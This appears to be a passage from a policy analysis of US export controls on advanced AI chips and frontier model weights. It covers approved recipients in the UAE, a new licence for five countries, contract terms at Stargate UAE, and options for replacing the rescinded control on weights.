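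A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS did not specify what to submit, but Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* recommends describing the company's compliance program, its structure and how it will use the chips. BIS will consider an applicant's compliance record, but it set no minimum standard for the building, the staff or the network. Approval thus depends on trust in the company, without the evidence about the site that the framework also required.

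In the preamble, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply to keep their status if they failed to become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. But the regulation itself ends their approval automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so becoming American companies may not be enough. BIS also did not define "U.S. companies". A new holding company in Delaware might meet a legal definition, but it would change little if the same people in Abu Dhabi controlled it.

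When BIS rescinded the framework in November, it also removed the worldwide license requirement on which the July rule partly relied. It wrote a separate requirement for the UAE, with the exemption for approved recipients. Holland & Knight lists this as a new requirement, but in practice it continues the July arrangement, which Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) had described.

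The July rule did not give Saudi Arabia the same treatment. The country remains in the missile group, so chips for Humain need a license. xAI's approval in the UAE does not extend to Saudi Arabia.

### The license for five more countries

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a license requirement for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS threatened import restrictions or a lower export status for governments that tolerate evasion.

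Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license if their supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The first reports, covering November's shipments, were due on 1 December. WilmerHale notes that the license requirement otherwise depends only on the destination, regardless of how the buyer intends to use the chips.

The Dutch company from the earlier example no longer has to meet a security standard before it stores an American model at its data center in Malaysia, but it needs a license for new chips. An American competitor with a data center nearby needs neither a license under the five-country rule nor a security assessment.

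Exempting American companies makes sense if the danger is that chips will be diverted to China, because a large American cloud company has much to lose and BIS can easily enforce its rules against it. The exemption makes less sense for protecting weights. An intelligence service would target a data center regardless of where the operator's parent company is registered, and BIS removed the only rule that required the American operator to guard the site.

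BIS has described the exemption as covering chips "destined to" American companies, while Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes it as applying when either the company receiving the chips or the end user is American. The difference could decide whether a Malaysian landlord that bought chips and leased them to Microsoft needed a license. Until BIS clarifies this, the safer arrangement is for the American tenant to own the chips.

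### Negotiating the terms at Stargate UAE

Neither the UAE list nor the five-country license specifies how an operator should protect a model, so those terms have to be set in the contract. Stargate UAE is a useful case because an Emirati company builds the site, American companies operate it, and one of them develops frontier models. The companies' May 2025 announcement describes these roles but not the contract terms, so the terms below are ones an adviser to OpenAI and Oracle could reasonably seek.

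If Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, both companies are approved with no expiry date. If G42 owns the chips and leases them to Oracle, the project depends on G42's approval, and deliveries after 6 April 2027 would need a license unless BIS extended that approval. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the first 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 chips and the full gigawatt about 500,000, so most deliveries could fall after that date. The simplest solution is for G42 to own the land, building and power supply and for Oracle to own the servers. Oracle would also need the right to replace a contractor that lost its approval.

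Chip ownership also matters to lenders. Dechert warns that licensing limits can reduce the value of collateral. If a bank repossessed G42's chips, it would need a license to transfer them within the UAE to anyone other than an approved recipient, so it would have few potential buyers. Dechert advises lenders to include loan conditions that cover changes in customers, ownership or use. A lender to this project should at least ask what happens if G42's approval lapses.

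**Access to the hardware.** Anyone who can open a running server could steal the model weights. The contract should let only the operator's vetted staff into the server rooms, in pairs, and limit G42's engineers to the power and cooling equipment outside. This requires separate service corridors, which are far easier to negotiate before construction. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so OpenAI should plan as though its landlord and the host government were the same party, even if G42 acts in good faith.

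**Audit.** BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who can check that the chips are at the locations listed on the invoices. The contract should guarantee that officer entry and give Oracle the right to count the chips itself. To audit access to the weights, the parties need a log of every access, copied immediately to a system outside the UAE that nobody at the site can change. They could also adopt the framework's requirement for a yearly assessment by an outside firm, which no longer has legal force but is ready to use. G42 has a commercial reason to accept these terms, since evidence of compliance would help it when its own approval is reviewed.

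No contract between companies can stop a state from seizing servers on its own territory. OpenAI should therefore hold the encryption keys outside the country and be able to shut the servers down remotely, and G42 should have to tell OpenAI immediately about any official demand. A promise by the Emirati government not to demand access to the weights would be more valuable, but only the US government can realistically obtain one. Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 is a partial precedent, because it came with a binding agreement that gave both governments assurances about security.

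G42 will be concerned about paying for a site that an American company could switch off, which is a fair objection after the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models. A reasonable compromise would limit remote shutdown to listed events, such as an unexplained break-in or a government order for access, and require OpenAI to compensate G42 if it shut the site down without cause.

Approval in the UAE does not override the separate control on data centers that serve Chinese companies. That control sets a limit of 12 million TPP, which is about 300 of the newer chips, or 0.3 percent of the first phase. Many Chinese companies have offices in Dubai, and their subsidiaries count toward the limit. The contract should set one shared allowance for the whole site, well under 300 chips, because two sales teams could each stay within the limit but together exceed it. It should also require checks on customers'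 ultimate owners, which chip suppliers now have to ask about.

The UAE list requires every end user to be an approved recipient, and BIS did not say whether someone who rents computing time counts as an end user. Under its long-standing advice on cloud services, a bank that rents time on Oracle's servers receives no chips, so it should not count. But in November BIS described a company that uses more than half of a data center's computing power as its "remote end user." If one Emirati state-owned company rented most of the site, Oracle should ask BIS whether that company counts before signing.

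OpenAI needs no license to send its weights to Abu Dhabi, but it still has to decide which ones to send. The usual argument for hosting models near customers is speed. The Commerce Department promoted the campus as within about 3,200 kilometers of nearly half the world's population. Light in optical fiber makes a round trip over that distance in about 32 milliseconds, compared with about 110 between Abu Dhabi and Virginia. The difference is noticeable for a voice assistant but not for a model that reasons for half a minute before answering.

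OpenAI could therefore run smaller and older models in Abu Dhabi and answer the hardest questions from the United States, where it could keep its most capable weights. It would lose some of the benefit of the site, because the strongest models also need the most chips and Abu Dhabi has spare power. If OpenAI wants to run its best model there, it should confine the weights to a separate part of the site, limit how many people can copy them, and agree in advance on who will confirm that they are deleted when the lease ends.

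Training is harder to address in a deal. The framework's restriction on training controlled models outside the listed countries no longer applies. At half their peak speed, 100,000 GB200-generation chips could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days, so even the first phase would be large enough to train a controlled model. A clause barring frontier training at the site would restore the old protection, but the company that would have to ask for the clause is also the one most likely to want to do such training. The U.S. government could instead require it as a condition of a chip license or of a company's place on the approved list.

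## Choosing among controls that could replace the framework

BIS removed the control on weights in November 2026 without replacing it. The agency is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so companies and researchers can still ask for a replacement.

To compare the options, suppose an American developer has a closed model, trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, that finds and exploits unknown software flaws better than any published model. An American cloud company wants to keep a copy at its data center in Malaysia and sell access to banks across Southeast Asia. Under the diffusion framework, License Exception AIA would have allowed this if the site met the security standard. Today the company needs no license for the weights. Under the five-country rule, it also needs none for the chips if its supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

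| Option | What it would protect here | Who would pay | Easiest way around it | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights control with a compute threshold | The weights, and the site if BIS restored a security standard | The developer and the cloud company | Train with fewer operations, or report fewer | ECRA, as in 2025 |
| Weights control triggered by tested capabilities | The weights, if the model passed the test | The developer, through delay, and government testers | Hide the model's best performance | ECRA for the control; probably a new law to make testing compulsory |
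| Temporary listing under category 0Y521 | The weights, for a year at a time | The developer, which would need a license for nearly every foreign copy | Change the model until the description no longer fits | Existing rules, with agreement from the Defense and State departments |
| Security conditions on chip licenses | The site, whatever model it runs | Operators that need a license | Use a site that needs no license | Existing chip controls |
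| Agreement between governments | The weights, against the Malaysian government | The US, through whatever it offered in return | Malaysia breaks its promise secretly | The President's power to negotiate, and a BIS rule to carry out the terms |
| No control on weights | Nothing beyond the companies' own precautions | The public, if someone steals the model | None needed | None |

### Counting computation or testing the model

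The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could bring back a compute threshold quickly because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts the agency from the usual duty to consult the public before issuing a rule (BIS, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*, 2022). Developers can also predict whether the threshold would cover a model before they start training it.

The threshold would cover the model in the Malaysian case, but only because of the compute used to train it. A model of the same size that could not hack would also need a license, while a small model that was good at hacking would not. Anthropic says its tests after the June 2026 letter showed that its small Haiku 4.5 model could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. If so, a compute threshold would probably have controlled the wrong one of the two, or controlled one for no reason.

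According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, complained after that letter that Commerce had enormous power over frontier models and no standard for using it. A control triggered by tested capabilities would provide a standard. BIS already controls chips by measured performance, so an entry for models that complete a certain share of a set of hacking tasks would fit the existing list.

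The test would be hard to write. Evaluators would have to examine the model without its safeguards, because a thief could run the weights without them. A control on weights would therefore have to treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike.

The score also depends on how many attempts, which tools and how much computing power the testers give the model. Suppose the model succeeds at each hacking task in 10 percent of attempts. With one attempt per task it scores about 10 percent, but with ten independent attempts, where one success is enough, it scores about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). BIS would have to specify all three conditions, and should assume that a state would use plenty of attempts, tools and computing power.

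A developer that tested its own model would have a reason not to test it thoroughly. Government testers could do the work, but the June 2026 executive order relies on developers to volunteer their models. BIS could get around this by combining the two tests and requiring a license for closed models above a compute threshold until government testers had found them below the danger line. A small, specialized hacking model would still escape the license requirement, but BIS could add it by letter or by name.

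### A temporary published listing

Category 0Y521 temporarily covers sensitive items that no permanent entry on the control list describes. The Y stands for the item's type, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. In June 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, suggested using the category for AI models once the government had identified the technical parameters that concerned it. Developers would then at least know which models were controlled.

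BIS created the category in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012), which required a license for every country except Canada, with case-by-case review. To list an item, Commerce needs the Defense and State departments to agree that the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify the control. Commerce did not put the June letter through this interagency review.

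A listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed a matching control to an international body such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls. BIS can extend it beyond three years only if the head of BIS determines that doing so serves national security or foreign policy. BIS must publish every extension.

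The government has used the category only a few times. The June 2026 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* has two entries, both past their end dates. One is an epoxy that hides components from X-ray imaging, which BIS listed for a year in 2015. In 2016, BIS listed certain targets and related technology. BIS later recorded that the government asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group for a longer-term classification within a year of that listing. BIS has since emptied the entry for the targets.

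The other remaining entry is the closest precedent for AI. In January 2020 BIS listed software for training neural networks to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images. The government took its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, but the pandemic kept members from formally meeting in 2020 and limited their discussions in 2021. BIS extended the listing twice before it expired on 6 January 2023. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so an AI proposal could easily stall even without a pandemic.

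The 2020 entry also shows how a precise description can fail. It applied only to software with all four listed features, so a developer could have avoided the control by leaving out one of them, such as the graphical interface for marking objects. BIS may also identify an item by model number, but a developer can fine-tune a named model and rename it. An entry for the model in the Malaysian case would therefore also have to cover versions derived from it.

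Under the listing, the cloud company would have to apply for a license before sending the weights to Malaysia. BIS could attach security terms to the license, such as requiring a second person to approve every copy and keeping the encryption keys outside the country. These terms would apply to this model at this site, so BIS would not have to write one standard for all data centers.

The developer would face a bigger problem at home. If BIS listed the weights as technology, a foreign engineer would need a license to open them in California, and the only license exception for 0Y521 items covers the US government. BIS would have to copy the framework's exemption for permanent employees, or it might avoid the problem by listing the weights as software, because the deemed export rule covers source code but not machine-readable code, which weights resemble.

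Companies would have little recourse against a listing. Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs* says that they cannot formally appeal, only ask BIS to amend the regulation, and the firm wondered whether BIS had ever granted such a request. Delay would also hurt them, because the government has up to 90 days to decide a license application or refer it to the President, which is a long time for a product that a competitor may overtake within the year.

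### Conditions on chips and promises from governments

Security conditions on chip licenses have the firmest legal basis, since BIS has long controlled the chips and routinely attaches conditions to licenses. The January 2026 rule for China already requires buyers to screen remote users. A similar condition could require an operator to secure any frontier weights stored alongside the chips.

In the Malaysian case, however, there would be no license to attach the condition to. The American companies exempt from the five-country requirement are also the most likely to host an American model. BIS could make their exemption conditional on site security as well as monthly reports. That would still leave out countries where chips generally need no license. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that did need one before November, plus the five new ones. Poland was not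 on the framework's list of trusted partners, but a data center there can buy chips without a license unless it serves too many Chinese customers.

Conditions on new chips also do little about chips already installed. The Malaysian site probably already has far more chips than the model needs. BIS could argue, as it does for data centers with Chinese customers, that a change of use requires a new authorization, but storing a different file on the same servers is a weak example of a change of use.

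Only the host government can promise that its police will not seize the servers. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported that when the Trump administration dropped the framework, it planned to settle chip exports through bilateral agreements. Under such an agreement, Malaysia could promise not to demand access to the weights and to tell Washington about any official request for them. American officials could inspect the data center, but they could not verify that nobody had copied the weights.

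Such agreements also favor countries that have something to offer, as the UAE did with its investment. A poorer country might get no agreement at all, or accept terms that a later government would not honor.

### The case against controlling weights

Industry's first objection is the burden of compliance. Lisa Su, the head of the chip maker AMD, asked senators in May 2025 for "simple rules that can be easily applied," according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*. The framework's test for weights was not simple, especially the part that depended on other companies' models. The cost of securing a site is less of an obstacle for the cloud company in this case. If it spent $3 million on an assessor, guards and alarms at a site with $300 million of chips, security would equal 1 percent of the chips' cost. The same $3 million would be prohibitive for a bank that wanted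 to run the model in its own server room.

A second worry is that controls discourage investment by shrinking the market for American AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the same hearing that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed the right aim, though he added that this did not rule out guardrails. Nobody has measured how a weights control alone would affect investment. BIS never enforced the only such control, and most complaints were about chip quotas. Theft could also discourage investment, because a developer earns less from a model its competitors also have.

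The more serious objection is that customers will choose Chinese models whose weights they can download and keep. Microsoft's Brad Smith said the framework signaled to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us," ABC News reported. In Lawfare in July 2026, Graylin and Rosenwasser cited usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models had under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

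Those figures show a real shift, but they are weak evidence about the effects of weights controls. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around, and the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing. More importantly, the shift happened while BIS was not enforcing any control on weights, so price and quality must explain much of it. The framework also did not restrict API access, so the Southeast Asian banks could have used the American model from a server in Virginia. Only those that needed it hosted nearby would have had a reason to switch. The argument is much stronger against orders like the June letter, which cut off every customer.

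R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who gets it easily. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos, which found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in other widely used software. R Street argues that limiting access to the model did not contain this ability for long. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* concludes that Washington should abandon export controls that don't work and let defensive tools spread.

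### The case for controlling them

Supporters of a control start from the harm a stolen copy can do. Just Security points out that whoever holds one can run, alter or study the model freely. Security researchers have added to this case since 2025. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, wrote their SL5 draft to address attacks by the most capable states. No American export rule now requires a foreign site to be secure against even ordinary burglary.

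Some critics of export controls are open to controlling certain models. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the chip controls a cautionary tale, but write that a control on a model with Mythos's hacking skills "could be justifiable" because misuse of the model could give an attacker real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure.

A control's effect depends on how soon anyone can download an equally good model. The US government's evaluations in 2026 put two leading Chinese models roughly six to eight months behind American frontier models. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites independent measures that place it within one generation of those models. If the government's estimates hold, even a perfect control on one model would protect an advantage for little more than half a year.

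For most uses of AI, a lead this short is too little to justify a worldwide license requirement. Hacking is different because defenders can use the time. If a bank's software supplier can run the model first, it can fix the flaws the model finds before attackers have an equally good tool. Six months would allow many important fixes, though plenty of organizations take longer to install them. The lag figures also measure overall ability, so a Chinese laboratory that concentrated on hacking could catch up in that area sooner.

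A control on closed weights cannot cover open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export rules can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Requiring a license to publish would raise the free speech question that the encryption cases left open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech. BIS would then need at least firm deadlines and court review, which a 0Y521 listing does not provide.

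### Matching the control to the lead

For the Malaysian case, a temporary listing based on government tests looks better than the alternatives. Its one-year term is longer than the estimated lag, so BIS would rarely need an extension, and it could end the listing early once a published model passed the same hacking tests. This would serve the same purpose as the framework's published-model floor without requiring a guess about how many operations a competitor had used. Commerce would also have to get other departments to agree and publish its description, which it did not do in June.

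The listing should cover few models, because BIS has too few officials and engineers to review many applications. It would also work best alongside a promise from the Malaysian government, since a license binds the cloud company but not the Malaysian police. If an operator's main risk is that Chinese customers will rent its chips, a weights control would add nothing, because the November rule already addresses that risk.

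The choice depends largely on whether Chinese companies keep publishing model weights. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions, including on open-weight models. If it imposed them, the best downloadable models could fall further behind, and a stolen American model would stay valuable for longer. BIS might then have to extend its listing, which would require a proposal to Wassenaar or a similar body.
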